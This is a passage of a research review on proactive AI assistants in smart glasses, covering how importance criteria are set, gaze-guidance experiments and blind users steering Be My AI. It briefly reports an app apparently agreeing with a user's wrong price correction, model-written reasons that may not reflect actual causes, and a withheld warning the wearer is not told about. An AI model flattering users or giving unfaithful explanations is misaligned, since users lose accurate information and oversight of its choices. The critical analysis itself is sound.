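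Wearers of AiGet have some control. They choose their interests from 14 topics and 58 values and can add their own. A ring with buttons lets them cancel a remark, mute the sound or switch off proactive remarks, but none of the buttons changes the formula. AiGet also shows a picture with a box around what the remark refers to, but doesn't show why it was chosen. Four of the early participants noticed that the gaze patterns of someone deep in thought can look just like those of someone with nothing to do. They said they would probably switch the assistant off when they were deep in thought.

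### Waiting for the right moment

AiGet uses a timer to space out its remarks. *ProMemAssist* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), built by a team mostly from Meta, instead tries to estimate whether the wearer has enough working memory free to take in another one. Working memory is the small store in which people briefly hold information they are using, such as a phone number they are about to dial.

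The glasses detect objects and transcribe speech, and the system treats the results as the current contents of the wearer's working memory. It groups them into an episode, such as setting a table for guests, and a language model drafts messages that might help. A timing predictor then weighs each message's relevance and importance against displacement, where the message pushes something else out of memory, and interference, where it disrupts what the wearer is trying to keep in mind. The system speaks the message if its relevance and importance outweigh these effects, and otherwise defers or discards it.

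Pu and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined dinner party. Alex puts a bottle of wine near the edge of the table, and the system drafts a warning not to tip it over. Before the glasses deliver it, a friend asks how many eggs are in the fridge, and Alex goes to count them. The warning is still as relevant and important, but interrupting Alex would now be more disruptive, so the system defers it. When he comes back with the count, an interruption would be less disruptive, so the glasses give the warning and he moves the bottle.

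Waiting is probably right in most kitchens, but the predictor delayed the warning for the sake of an accurate egg count while the bottle stood near the edge. Alex might have accepted that risk, but nothing in the scenario tells him that a warning was being held back. He therefore couldn't object to the delay, as he could have to a bad remark.

The system also can't observe working memory. It infers what the wearer has in mind from what the camera and microphone pick up, but a spoon can be in full view without the wearer thinking about it. Pu and colleagues say they don't offer a definitive model of cognition. In their study, twelve participants did four tasks, such as packing for a trip, with either ProMemAssist or a language model that had similar prompts and controlled when it spoke. ProMemAssist was more selective, and participants responded to it more positively and had negative reactions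 less often. Part of that benefit may come from speaking less, which gives an assistant fewer chances to annoy people.

Timing matters a great deal on one recent benchmark. In *MemoProAgent* (2026), a model watches continuous video from the wearer's viewpoint and must decide, without being asked, when something in a long-term memory is worth mentioning. GPT-5.3-Chat scored 96 per cent when given the right memory at the right time, 38 per cent without the timing, and 15 per cent without the memory. The paper also distinguishes relevance from importance, since a memory can be relevant to the scene without justifying an interruption.

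*ProactEgoMem* (2026) tests whether an agent can decide for itself what to remember. At the simpler level, the agent sends the wearer a timely message. At the higher level, it starts, maintains and ends a background memory tool on its own initiative. Because the agent decides when to start recording, the wearer could hardly agree to each recording in advance.

### Learning what the wearer likes

*ProAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lets wearers describe themselves in ordinary sentences, called personas, such as "I am price-sensitive". Wearers can also react aloud to the help they get. If a wearer says that she doesn't want bus times at a certain stop, a language model combines the remark with her location and writes a new persona to that effect. This is one of the easiest published ways for a wearer to change a criterion, because she needs no menu and no knowledge of how the system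 works.

When a new persona conflicts with an old one, ProAgent replaces the old one, and Yang and colleagues describe no step at which the wearer approves the change. A cross remark could therefore overwrite a persona that she had written carefully herself. The system also groups personas by situation. It detects objects in the camera image, guesses from them whether she is shopping, cooking or travelling, and consults only the personas for that situation. If it mistook a market for a kitchen, it might not consult the persona that describes her as price-sensitive.

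Personas are only one part of ProAgent's criterion. The camera normally takes a picture once a minute, or every five seconds when the wearer moves or comes near certain kinds of place, including shops, stations, restaurants and museums. A vision-language model then predicts whether she needs help and can call up a tool, such as a bus timetable or a price comparison. Two checks can block the resulting message before she sees it. One withholds the message if fewer than about a fifth of the visual details in successive frames match, on the theory that a steady view means she is interested. The other withholds messages that resemble recent ones.

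When Yang and colleagues removed these checks, the number of messages that reached the wearer nearly doubled. A lower threshold for the steadiness check would catch more moments when people want help, but would also produce more unwanted help. The team chose the value with the best overall trade-off across their data. Every wearer gets the same threshold, although some would accept three useless remarks to avoid missing a train and others would not.

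Wearers had a larger role in the evaluation of ProAgent. Twenty volunteers recorded 92 hours of their own lives in five cities, watched the recordings and marked the periods in which they would have accepted help. These periods lasted 2.8 minutes on average. The volunteers are a much better source of labels than strangers on Mechanical Turk, though the model had learned from a separate dataset that other people had annotated. ProAgent's decisions about when to help were up to 27.7 per cent more accurate than those of competing systems. Removing the personas lowered F1, a score that accounts for both missed needs and false alarms, by 15.1 per cent, so what wearers said about themselves did affect the help they got.

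Even these labels were incomplete. Participants sometimes left a moment unmarked, such as one for a reminder to get up from the desk, but found the reminder reasonable when they saw it. They may have overlooked something they wanted, or people may approve of most harmless suggestions once somebody has made them. The difference matters for claims that a wearer endorses her glasses' choices, because people more readily approve of a suggestion after the fact than ask for it beforehand.

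Of the same twenty people, 85 per cent viewed ProAgent's help positively and would use it in daily life, and three quarters found the content useful. Opinions differed most about price comparisons. Some participants wanted them for expensive goods but not everyday ones, others preferred to check prices themselves, and some felt that this kind of help was promotional. ProAgent had no sponsor, and offered the comparisons because a model predicted that someone looking at a product would want to know its price elsewhere. The suspicion of promotion was mistaken but reasonable, because an honest price comparison and a paid one look the same to the user. The questionnaire covered timing, usefulness, intrusion and satisfaction, but not whether people felt able to control or understand the system's choices.

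In some activities, the task determines much of what is important. *Pro²Assist* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for tasks with fixed steps, such as making tea. It combines expert knowledge of the steps with the wearer's head and hand movements, which show roughly what she is attending to and how far she has got. If she has put the tea bag in the mug, the next thing that matters is steeping it. Of twenty participants, 90 per cent found the assistant useful, and those who didn't know the task agreed most strongly. A wearer can look up the steps in a recipe and dispute them, which she can't do with a learned score. However, the assistant might often correct someone who prefers to make tea in a different order.

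### Choosing after the question

An assistant with a long record of the wearer's life has to leave most of it out when answering a question, because a model can process only a limited amount at once. *Egocentric Co-Pilot* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) selects what to include after the wearer asks something. The system keeps a log of short text descriptions of what the camera saw and transcripts of what the wearer asked. When a question concerns the distant past, the system divides the log into chunks of, for example, an hour. A language model checks whether each chunk is relevant to the question and summarises only the relevant ones. The model that answers the question then receives these summaries and a detailed account of recent events.

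This method selects what matters at least partly by the wearer's question. If she asks where she left her umbrella, the system looks for umbrellas. If the answer is useless, she can ask which benches she sat on and get a different selection from the same log. Rephrasing would not have helped if the system had kept only five descriptions. But the method works only because the system keeps the whole log, including entries about other people who did not know they were in it.

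The wearer also relies on the model that judges relevance. On EgoLife, a set of questions about long recordings, the system got 40.9 per cent right, and 38.9 per cent when Yang, Huang and colleagues removed the compression. Using a smaller model to select the chunks lowered the score by 2.6 points, slightly more than removing the compression did. The difference is small, but it suggests that a poor selector can be worse than none. In some of the failures the team examined, the compression had left out relevant events. A wearer would have trouble noticing this, because she isn't told which hours the model passed over.

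Some details never get into the log. *ProMemAgent* (2026), a system that reminds people of things they meant to do later, also turns video and sound into text before storing them, and the paper acknowledges that this may lose fine detail. If the text says that the wearer sat on a bench but omits the umbrella, the wearer cannot recover that detail later by asking the system.

Egocentric Co-Pilot has one feature that lets the wearer correct the criterion before the selection takes place. When a request is ambiguous, a component weighs the value of a clarifying question against the trouble of asking it, and may ask which of two things she means. The developers, however, have decided how much trouble a question is worth. Independent raters watched recordings of the assistant, without knowing which system they were watching, and judged whether it had understood the request and completed the task.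 They gave it 4.70 out of 5, compared with 4.92 for a human. But the raters were not its wearers, and a recording of a good answer can't show what the compression omitted.

### Acting only on request

In *VisionClaw*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026) connected Ray-Ban Meta glasses to Gemini and to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can browse the web, send email and use other software. The glasses send about one picture a second to Gemini, but the system acts only when the wearer speaks. For example, she can hold up a book and tell the system to add it to her Amazon basket if the reviews are good.

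With a system like this, often the wearer alone decides what is important, but sometimes the agent does. VisionClaw's authors used it in their own lives for several weeks. One could tell it to archive every email except Sara's, which required no model to judge importance. Another asked the agent to sort an inbox by urgency, which left that judgement to the agent. The agent also makes a choice when it fills the Amazon basket, because it searches the shop and picks a matching item. Across 555 recorded interactions, each spoken command led to 3.2 tool uses on average, and one led to 27, so the agent may make many choices while carrying out a single request.

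In a laboratory study, twelve people did four tasks with VisionClaw, with glasses that could see but not act, and with a phone agent that could act but not see. They worked 13 to 37 per cent faster with VisionClaw. They also felt more in control with it than with the glasses that couldn't act, even though those glasses left them to do every task by hand. Liu and colleagues suggest that people feel more in control when they have less to do. Yet the participants successfully completed 97.9 per cent of tasks by hand and 85.4 per cent with VisionClaw. The difference was not statistically significant in such a small study, but it is a reason not to treat feeling in control as proof of being in control. VisionClaw succeeded only 58 per cent of the time when taking notes from a receipt, and most of its failures came from misreading small print.

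Participants noticed the problem. Some wanted to do certain tasks themselves, and one said you would always have to double-check. In the laboratory and in daily use, people wanted more feedback during and after a task so they could step in, or review and edit the result. Without a screen, the authors sometimes couldn't tell whether a task was still running or had failed. They trusted the system with small jobs but checked important emails and purchases on a screen. All four authors knew how the software worked, so other people would probably find it harder to spot a mistake.

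A system that acts only on request can still sense continuously. One author realised during a casual conversation that it was worth keeping and told VisionClaw to save it. The microphone had been on all along, so the wearer could decide after the device had recorded, as with Mann's five-minute loop. Liu and colleagues expect glasses to be able to capture sound and video around the clock soon, and they leave open what an assistant should keep. They mention scoring memories by importance, recency and relevance as a starting point, but somebody would again have to define importance.

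A system can also use a wearer's earlier requests to decide what help to offer later. *Memento* (2026), which is unrelated to the brain-signal system of the same name, stores what a wearer has said to her assistant, along with the place, time and object concerned. When a similar situation recurs, it brings back the old exchange without being asked. The wearer would probably recognise the selection because it consists of her own words. But a single question about the coffee stall is weak evidence that she wants to hear about it every Saturday, since she may have asked because she was waiting for a friend.

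### Why a stated reason may not be the cause

A wearer who asked one of these assistants why it had mentioned the coffee stall would probably get a fluent answer. AiGet's model writes a justification for its marks, and ProAgent's model writes a "thought trace" about the scene before it predicts whether help is needed. But these texts don't settle why the system chose what it did, so asking the assistant is not enough to inspect its choices.

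A language model, however, produces a reason as it produces any other text, by generating words that fit what came before. "You like coffee" is a plausible reason for mentioning a coffee stall even if the wearer's taste in coffee had no effect on the choice. A reason written after the choice can't have caused it. Writing the reason first is better, because the model then works from it when choosing. Yang, Xu and colleagues found that training with thought traces made ProAgent's predictions 3.6 per cent more accurate, so the traces seem to help.

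ProAgent's written thoughts still don't show why it made a particular choice. Human annotators marked when help was needed, and a larger AI model then wrote the descriptions that ProAgent learned to produce as its thoughts. The data didn't include the annotators' reasons. ProAgent therefore learned to produce a model's description of a scene followed by a human's judgement, and the two may not be connected in the way the text suggests.

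The model also has no information about the rest of the software. Suppose ProAgent's trace records that the wearer is comparing headphones and would benefit from a price check, but she turns her head and only 18 per cent of the visual details match. The steadiness check blocks the message because the match is below 20 per cent, and the trace does not include that reason. No model could explain why the glasses ignored the handwritten notice at the market either, because none had received the picture.

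Changing the wearer's profile is a better test of why an assistant made a remark than asking it. If the assistant says it mentioned a stall because the wearer likes coffee, a researcher can delete coffee from her profile, replay the same minute of video and see whether the remark disappears. If it remains, her liking for coffee wasn't necessary for the choice, though it may have been one of several sufficient reasons. Yang, Xu and colleagues ran this kind of test on the whole system by removing the personas, and showed that personas matter on average. That result doesn't show whether a persona was behind the remark a wearer has just heard. To find out, somebody would have to keep the video and rerun the system, probably more than once, because models can give different answers to the same input. The developers could offer this as a service, but they would have to store more pictures of bystanders.

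### Who sets the criterion

No single party sets the criterion for importance in any of these systems. Wearers have the most influence over topics and requests. Developers choose the cut-offs, which can matter as much as the topics, and models make many of the remaining judgements. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (Gao, Sui and colleagues, 2026), a review of 163 papers, lists proactive assistance under human control among seven directions for future research, so the field still treats this as an open problem. A dash in the table means that the party has no substantial part in setting the criterion.

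| System | Annotators | Developers | Model following a prompt | Inferred profile | Wearer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee, Ghosh and Grauman | Mark important people and objects | Choose the cues | – | – | – |
| *Memento* (brain signals) | – | Decide which signals count | – | Moments of attention | – |
| AiGet | – | Write the formula and set the cut-off | Marks each factor 0 or 1 | Intentions, from gaze | Lists her interests and asks questions |
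| ProMemAssist | – | Choose which benefits and costs to weigh | Drafts the messages | Contents of working memory | – |
| ProAgent | Mark when help is needed | Set the delivery thresholds | Predicts needs and writes new personas | Personas, from feedback | Writes personas and gives feedback |
| Pro²Assist | – | Supply knowledge of the task | Judges what help is due | Current step and focus, from movement | – |
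| Egocentric Co-Pilot | – | Set the length of chunks and summaries | Judges the relevance of each chunk | – | Asks the question |
| VisionClaw | – | Write the general instructions | Chooses how to carry out the request | – | Makes the request |

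## Experiments on what wearers notice and remember

People who tried AiGet and ProAgent could rate only the help they received, so their ratings can't show what they overlooked while attending to it. Psychologists and engineers have studied a simpler version of the problem, in which a display draws attention to one object and the researchers measure where people look or what they remember. Displays can clearly direct where people look. There is some evidence that people then take in less of everything else, and much weaker evidence that they can be guided without noticing.

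### Making one thing stand out

Saliency is how strongly something in a scene draws attention, as a red coat does in a grey crowd. Saliency modulation increases an object's saliency without adding an arrow or label, for instance by making the object a little sharper and more colourful than its surroundings. *Directing attention and influencing memory with visual saliency modulation* (2011) reports three video experiments that tested whether viewers were aware of the change, where they looked and what they remembered. The results suggest that modulation shifted viewers' attention and influenced their recall of the selected regions without their perceiving the change.

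Video is easy to alter because the computer controls every pixel. See-through glasses can only add light, so they can't darken whatever surrounds the target. For *Look over there!* (2022), Sutton, Langlotz and colleagues built glasses that capture the scene from the wearer's viewpoint and add light to change its colour, contrast and sharpness. In their main experiment, 20 people looked at ten photographs for five seconds each, with and without these changes. The targets were areas that few people otherwise look at. To track eyes accurately, the team filmed the view through the glasses and showed it to participants in a virtual reality headset.

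The eye tracking was usable for 19 people. Modulation led more of them to look at the target in nine of the ten pictures, and those who looked did so about 0.7 seconds sooner (an effect size of 1.09, where 0.8 counts as large). But in some pictures only five or six people looked at the target. When the researchers repeated the experiment with people looking directly through the glasses, they got usable data from only eight. Modulation again drew more looks to the target, but it was unclear whether people looked sooner.

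Smith and Henderson (2010), in *The causal influence of visual salience on gaze guidance during scene search*, found that increasing a target's saliency significantly affected where people looked, but removing it had little effect. If that holds for glasses, a company that wanted wearers to overlook a stall would do better to emphasise its neighbour than to make the stall less salient, as with the sharpened litter in Turner's example.

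### Whether people notice the guidance

A wearer can object to guidance only if she knows about it. Participants in the 2022 experiment rated the modulated pictures 4.3 out of 7 for naturalness, compared with 5.3 for the originals, and found them more obtrusive. They evidently saw some difference, although the ratings don't show that they knew which object the glasses were promoting. Sutton and colleagues concluded that the earlier evidence for imperceptible modulation was "feeble", and that modulation works without being visible only within a very narrow range.

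Sutton, Langlotz and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly in a later experiment, *Flicker Augmentations*. They showed 28 people 80 photographs in which the target flickered, was modulated, was circled or had no guidance, with the guidance set at four strengths. At the weakest setting, people noticed only the circle, and only the circle affected where they looked. At higher settings all three methods worked. Flicker generally drew the eye fastest and was usually the most conspicuous. So, at least with these methods, guidance didn't work unless people noticed it.

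When a picture had not been modified, the same participants still reported a modification about half the time. The glasses may have slightly changed how the picture looked, or participants may have expected a change because the researchers had told them that some pictures contained one. Either way, a wearer's feeling that her glasses are steering her is poor evidence that they are doing so.

Tosa, Hattori and colleagues (2024), in *ChromaGazer*, used a less obvious cue, in which two colours alternate so fast that people see roughly the colour in between. They asked 29 people to find characters in crowded *Where's Wally?* pictures on a monitor. The subtle version of the cue sped up the search (r = 0.425, a medium effect), though a visible circle helped much more (r = 0.835). The paper's title calls this colour vibration imperceptible, but the team set its strength at the level where people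 in an earlier test had a 75 per cent chance of seeing that a patch differed from plain colour. Viewers also rated the pictures with the subtle cue as less natural than the originals. The team suggests using the technique in advertisements to draw people to a product without spoiling the design. A viewer might then notice that the picture looked odd without realising that it was meant to sell her something.

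The best candidate for hidden guidance shows the two eyes different things. Maquiling, Li and Kasneci (2024), in *Imperceptible Gaze Guidance Through Ocularity in Virtual Reality*, asked people to find one oddly tilted bar in a grid of 660. The headset showed one special bar to both eyes and the rest to only one eye, a difference that viewers can hardly perceive because the brain merges the two images. When the special bar was the target, the 15 people analysed took 2.7 seconds on average and were right 96 per cent of the time. When it was a different bar, they took 4.8 seconds and were right 78 per cent of the time. Their first look went to the side with the special bar about four times in five, even when this led them away from the target.

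The experiment included no formal test of awareness, and some participants commented that a bar "stood out". The technique would also be hard to transfer to see-through glasses, where every real object reaches both eyes. The condition closest to this showed one bar to a single eye and the others to both, and it made no significant difference to the search. Maquiling and colleagues nevertheless think future versions should consider users' consent, since the cue can influence people without their knowledge.

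They also describe an older method that would be especially hard for a wearer to inspect. It changes the brightness or colour of something at the edge of her vision, tracks her eyes and stops the change before she looks directly at it, so if she wondered what had caught her attention, she would find only an ordinary object.

### What people miss while they follow a guide

If additions redirect attention, as Hasselberger claims, people who follow a cue should see less of everything else. In the 2022 experiment, viewers explored about 18 per cent of a picture with saliency modulation and 12 per cent with a circle round the target. However, the circled version always came last, so some viewers may have been tired of the picture. The 2024 experiment mixed the order, and flicker still reduced exploration more than the other methods at every setting except the weakest.

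In a second experiment for the 2024 paper, people wore a HoloLens 2, Microsoft's augmented reality headset, and fetched tools from a table. Across the 23 people with usable eye tracking, constant flicker on the right tool shortened the search by an average of 1.49 seconds, and flicker that stopped when they looked at the tool shortened it by 0.89 seconds. Neither version significantly shortened the whole task. Most participants said they concentrated less or attended less to the surrounding tools, and some didn't check that they had picked the right one. Two people missed having the flicker when it was off or felt stupid because they couldn't remember where anything was. These are participants' own impressions, and Sutton and colleagues didn't test their memory of the table.

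Kumaran, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested memory in *Scene Awareness While Using Multiple Navigation Aids in AR Search*. They had 24 people search for virtual gems in a museum-themed space of about 208 square metres, with no aid, with arrows placed in the scene or with a small radar fixed on the display. After each round, participants saw a list of four objects and said which had been there. They remembered the objects that had been present significantly less often with the radar than with no aid. The estimated effect was −1.87 on a log-odds scale, so someone with an even chance of remembering an object without an aid would have about a 13 per cent chance with the radar.

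That effect is large but very uncertain. Each condition has only 48 answers about objects that were present (24 people, two objects each), and the standard error is consistent with anything from about 5 to 31 per cent. The arrows did not differ significantly from either the radar or no aid. All the objects tested were virtual models, so the result doesn't show that people overlooked the physical room. Still, participants had a reason to look around, because they knew a memory test was coming and had been told to attend to their surroundings. One participant explained that "once you have the radar you simply follow the radar".

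In six further rounds, people could switch each aid on or off. Only 14 of the 24 reported doing so, and eight kept both on throughout, even though the researchers had deliberately made the arrows unstable in some rounds. Although switching was easy, many left an aid on even when it was distracting or useless. Some may have thought that turning it off wasn't worth the trouble. Participants couldn't have seen from the display that the radar was making them worse at remembering the room.

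The same laboratory tested a different kind of guide in *On the Go with AR* (Kim, Bullock and colleagues, 2025). Twenty-four people searched a corridor for gems, and in half the rounds a green ring at waist height set their path and pace. A virtual Godzilla, 1.9 metres tall, stood in a side passage the whole time. Sixteen people noticed it, but only one of them first noticed it while following the ring. If the ring made no difference, a split this uneven would occur about once in 1,900 experiments. People also noticed Godzilla less often when virtual decoration covered much of the corridor. But keeping up with the ring was a second task, and people turned their heads less while doing it. A spoken "turn left" would probably leave a wearer freer to look around.

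### Remembering what was real

After the last round, Kim and colleagues gave a surprise memory test on six beach objects in the corridor, three physical and three virtual. People recalled both kinds about equally well. In earlier experiments, people remembered physical objects much worse than virtual ones, but they had searched only for virtual gems. This time half the gems were real lamps, and the researchers think the search task explains the different result. If so, augmented reality doesn't weaken memory of the physical world in general, and what people remember depends heavily on what the device gives them to look for. With three objects of each kind, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

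Participants also had to say whether each object they remembered was physical or virtual. They sometimes remembered a physical object as virtual but never the reverse, a large effect (r = 0.605). People can readily tell the headset's images from real things, so the error probably arose in memory. Turner worried about wearers who can't tell what is real while they look at it, but a wearer might see that the cheese stall is real and be unsure a week later whether it was part of the display.

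Kunapuli, Dirksen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Object Recall in an Object-Rich AR Office Scene*, placed 16 physical and 16 virtual objects in an office. Thirty-two people stood in the doorway for eight rounds of 45 seconds and selected objects from a list. Halfway through, they took a surprise memory test on objects that had not been on the list and were then told to expect another. They answered 68 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They remembered virtual objects slightly better, mainly large and medium-sized ones, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for other factors.

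They also reconstructed what each person had seen, frame by frame, and calculated how salient each object was. Saliency did not significantly predict memory. The best predictor was how long an object had been near the centre of the person's view, followed by whether the person knew about the test. Time in view accounted for only 3.3 per cent of the variation in recall, and all the measured factors together for 6.3 per cent. Kunapuli and colleagues suspect that subtle highlighting may be too weak to affect memory much. They measured the saliency objects already had and didn't change it, so their finding doesn't refute the 2011 result. A cue might still improve memory by making people look at something for longer.

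### What a few minutes with a headset can show

These experiments are good evidence about the first seconds or minutes after a visual cue appears. Because the same people worked with and without most of the cues, the comparisons can also show what those cues caused. But the participants were mostly young adults, researchers rather than an AI model chose the targets in advance, and nobody wore a device long enough to get used to it. After months with AI summaries, a wearer might learn to ignore them or might stop looking for things she expects the glasses to mention, and results from a 45-second round are compatible with both.

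These experiments also didn't test spoken remarks about the wearer's surroundings. The nearest evidence comes from the office experiment. In half the rounds, participants listened to a stream of code words and pressed a button when they heard "charlie". Listening made them worse at selecting objects but didn't significantly affect their memory of the room. However, the code words had nothing to do with the office, whereas a remark like "There is a coffee stall on your left" takes up attention and also directs it to something nearby.

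### The missing experiment

None of these experiments changed the importance criterion while keeping the scene the same and then tested whether people could detect what the device had left out. Kunapuli and colleagues propose parts of such a study. They would highlight some objects to see whether people remember them better, and repeat the office task without augmented reality.

The experiment could take place in a staged market with actors, to avoid recording bystanders who hadn't agreed to it. Everyone would wear the same speaker-only glasses and walk the same route. The system would favour bargains for one group and safety for another, a third group would write their own criterion, and a fourth would hear nothing. The remarks would all be true, and the three groups that heard them would get the same number, at the same points on the route. Afterwards, they would all take a surprise test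 on the prices, the allergy cards and some details that no remark had mentioned. If the bargain group remembered fewer allergy cards than the silent group, the remarks would have made them miss cards they could otherwise have noticed.

To test whether people detect an omission, the researchers would have to give them a stated rule, such as that the glasses mention every coffee stall. The glasses would then mention all four stalls to half the participants and only three to the rest, and the researchers would ask everyone whether a stall was missing. As people often report changes that never happened, the researchers would have to compare correct reports with false alarms, using a standard measure of sensitivity:

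d′ = z(correct reports) − z(false alarms)

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, and a d′ of zero means that people can't tell the difference. If 60 per cent of those who heard about three stalls said that one was missing, and 50 per cent of those who heard about all four said the same, d′ would be only 0.25, even though 60 per cent alone looks like a fair rate of detection. For comparison, memory for objects in the office experiment had a d′ of 0.98. A further group could hear about all four stalls with one price wrong, to test whether omissions are harder to catch than false statements.

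A surprise test works only once per person, so each condition needs its own group. If each participant answered one critical question, the researchers would need about 95 people per group to reliably distinguish rates of 40 and 60 per cent, whereas the experiments above analysed between 8 and 32 people in total. Asking each person more questions would reduce that number. To study months of use, the researchers could assign wearers to different criteria for a season, then send them through the market with the glasses switched off and test whether the group assigned to bargains still overlooked the allergy cards.

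## Field studies of blind people steering AI descriptions

Many blind people depend on AI descriptions in daily life, and have done so for much longer than anyone in those experiments wore a headset. They ask an app what is in the fridge or whether a shirt has a stain, and they act on the answer. If they doubt it, they can feel for things, ask somebody or try a second app, but often none of these is practical and they have to rely on the app's selection. Studies of blind users are therefore the best evidence so far of how much control people manage to exercise when they have a strong reason to want it.

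### Ten words in, 160 words out

In *Say It My Way*, Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied 11 blind people, four totally and seven legally blind, using Be My AI, a feature of the phone app Be My Eyes that describes photographs and answers questions about them. In an initial laboratory session, the researchers taught each participant ways of steering the app and set five tasks, such as finding the exit door. Participants then used the app in their daily lives for ten days, submitting between 22 and 48 conversations each and noting what they had wanted from it. In a final interview, they reviewed five or six of these conversations and described the answers they would have liked. The study collected 418 interactions, 55 in the laboratory and 363 over the ten days.

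Participants' inputs were much shorter than the replies they received. In the diaries, the median input was 10 words and the median reply was 160, which takes just over a minute to hear at 150 words a minute, though people can set their screen readers to speak faster. In the laboratory, the median input was 20 words and the median reply was 242.

The app's design explains part of this imbalance. Be My AI didn't let users attach a question to the first picture, so they had to go through a general description before they could ask for what they needed. Six of the 11 considered this a critical limitation. One of them, who was looking for her keys in an unfamiliar room, said she has a question in mind before she takes the picture. Zhang and colleagues' formula for AI glasses includes a term for what the wearer wants. Be My AI produced its first description without that information, although the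 user could have supplied it in a few words.

The researchers then sorted the diary conversations into three clusters, using the number of rounds and whether the participant reported success:

- 286 were short and successful, with a median of two rounds.
- 53 were unsuccessful, with a median of three rounds. They came from only five of the participants.
- 24 were long, with a median of 10.5 rounds and a maximum of 21, and had mixed results. In one of them, a woman needed ten rounds to find the ranch dressing in her refrigerator.

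Participants used the most steering techniques in the 24 long conversations and hardly any in the 53 failed ones, where they tended to stop early. One woman gave up after taking three pictures of a razor's packaging that all missed the instructions. The clusters can't show what makes a conversation succeed, because success was one of the two criteria that defined them.

### Five techniques, and the plain question

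Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues took the five techniques they taught from research on prompting language models.

| Technique | Example | What participants did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Binary feedback | "Helpful" or "Not helpful" | Ten tried it in the laboratory, but six disliked it as too vague |
| Style prompting | "Less detail" | Six used it in their diaries, mostly to get shorter answers |
| Intention prompting | "I want to gain muscle. Is this a good option of food?" | Nine tried it in the laboratory, and eight spoke well of it at the end |
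| Chain-of-thought prompting (giving the reason behind a request) | Saying that only the soup box matters, so the app should skip the other items | Five tried it in the laboratory, and few used it afterwards |
| Image-as-text prompting (describing what the thing looks like) | Asking for keys on a green, round keychain with raised letters | Ten expected to use it, but it appeared in under 7 per cent of diary conversations |

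The most common approach was to ask a question, such as what colour the pillows on the couch were, rather than use any of these techniques. People did so even in the laboratory, where the researchers had just told them to practise the techniques. One participant said she asks when she wants information and had forgotten about the rest. Another found questions more natural because they felt like a conversation.

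Blind people can steer AI descriptions, and some choose to. The researchers found some form of customisation in slightly over half of the conversations, including methods that participants had invented. One woman photographed her hand touching a bottle and asked whether to move it left, right, up or down. Two people who had seen no point in telling the app their goals later called doing so a favourite technique, and one of them discovered that the app carried his goal over to the next pictures. But these participants had received lessons and agreed to experiment, and the researchers paid each of them $300 for about 15 hours of work. People who buy AI glasses get no such encouragement, so they would probably steer less often than the participants did.

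Participants also steered less in unfamiliar places, where they might have needed it more. They customised 34 per cent of conversations there, compared with 55 per cent in familiar places, but the tasks differed from place to place, so unfamiliarity may not be the cause. They also customised slightly less often when they were in a hurry. A more basic problem with the image-as-text technique is that users must know what their belongings look like, and one woman wasn't sure how to describe her own keychain.

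An assistant that accepts instructions in ordinary language seems to let its user override almost everything it says, but she has to suspect that a different instruction would help, think of one, remember to give it while her hands are full, and give it again next time. Asking a plain question is much easier. For most users, being able to ask a question before the assistant describes anything would probably help more than prompting tips. Makers who cite free-form prompting as proof of user control are assuming a skill that few of their customers have.

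Even a successful correction can mislead. When the app gave the price of a dog bed as $699.90, a participant asked whether the sign actually said $69.99, and the app said it did. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues couldn't tell whether the app had checked the picture again or simply agreed with him. He had caught the mistake only because the price was absurd, and he would have had no reason to question a plausible misreading such as $59.99.

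### How much to say, and for how long to remember it

Participants wanted control over the length and detail of descriptions more than almost anything else. How much they wanted to hear depended on the situation. In the laboratory, people looking for the exit door liked to hear about everything around them, but at home and in a hurry they wanted only the answer. One man suggested a "hurry button" that, when he was checking his clothes, would tell him only whether there was a stain.

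Other preferences varied from person to person. The same man wanted to hear which of dozens of shades of blue a garment was, while a woman blind from birth wanted only broad categories such as black or red, so no single default could suit both. He had lost his sight later in life, and earlier research suggests that such preferences may depend on a person's visual history.

Be My AI did not keep users' preferences after a conversation ended. One woman asked about colour and marbling each time she photographed meat and thought the app should have remembered after the first time. The researchers knew about this limitation and asked participants to use the techniques as if the app would remember. This showed what people would want an assistant to retain, but it also makes the main finding harder to interpret. People may have stuck to plain questions partly because anything they taught the app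 would be lost. The same users might steer an assistant more if it had a memory, but a ten-day study of an app without one could not test this.

*Describe Now* (Cheema, Seifi and Fazli, 2025) tested a simpler control, a pair of buttons. Twenty blind and low-vision people watched seven short videos and decided when to hear a description. Pressing C paused the video for a concise description of up to 25 words, and pressing D paused it for a detailed one of up to 100. Participants felt more in control and more actively involved than with ordinary audio description, which runs at fixed times, but they also reported a higher mental workload. With this design, viewers have to decide when a description is worth having while also following the soundtrack.

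The two buttons changed what the descriptions included as well as their length. Cheema and colleagues found that the concise descriptions often left out on-screen text that the detailed ones included. A verbosity setting therefore also filters details by importance, and the model determines what is cut first. A wearer who chose "concise" to save time could stop hearing about any street signs without having asked for that.

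A pilot test with a blind user exposed a second weakness. Videos that had only music were difficult because nothing in the sound hinted at when to ask. The researchers therefore chose videos with speech for the main study, such as one in which a woman tells viewers to stop wearing their tops "like this". A button works when the user has a clue that she is missing something. The handwritten notice at the market made no sound, so it would not have given her that clue.

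### "Not there" and "not seen"

In *LifeInsight*, Mathis and Schöning (2025) describe an assistant with a wearable camera, a microphone and a single button for asking questions. To find out what it should do, they had ten blind and low-vision people record a week of their lives with GoPro cameras. Thirteen people then tried the assistant in six everyday situations, and it could tell jars apart or report the state of a candle.

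Gao and colleagues describe a participant who was looking for a watch on a table. The assistant answered several times that no watch was visible, and the participant concluded that the watch wasn't on the table. It was there, but outside the camera's view.

The answer was correct about the picture but wrong about the table, which was what the participant wanted to know about. A sighted person who does not see an object at first will glance round the rest of the table, almost without noticing, before concluding that it is not there. The participant could not do this, and the answer did not indicate how much of the table the camera had covered.

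A little probability shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the chance, before any answer, that the watch is on the table. If it is, let *c* be the chance that it lies within the picture and *d* the chance that the model then reports it. If the model never invents a watch, the chance that the watch is on the table after one "no" is

P(there | "no") = p(1 − cd) / [p(1 − cd) + (1 − p)]

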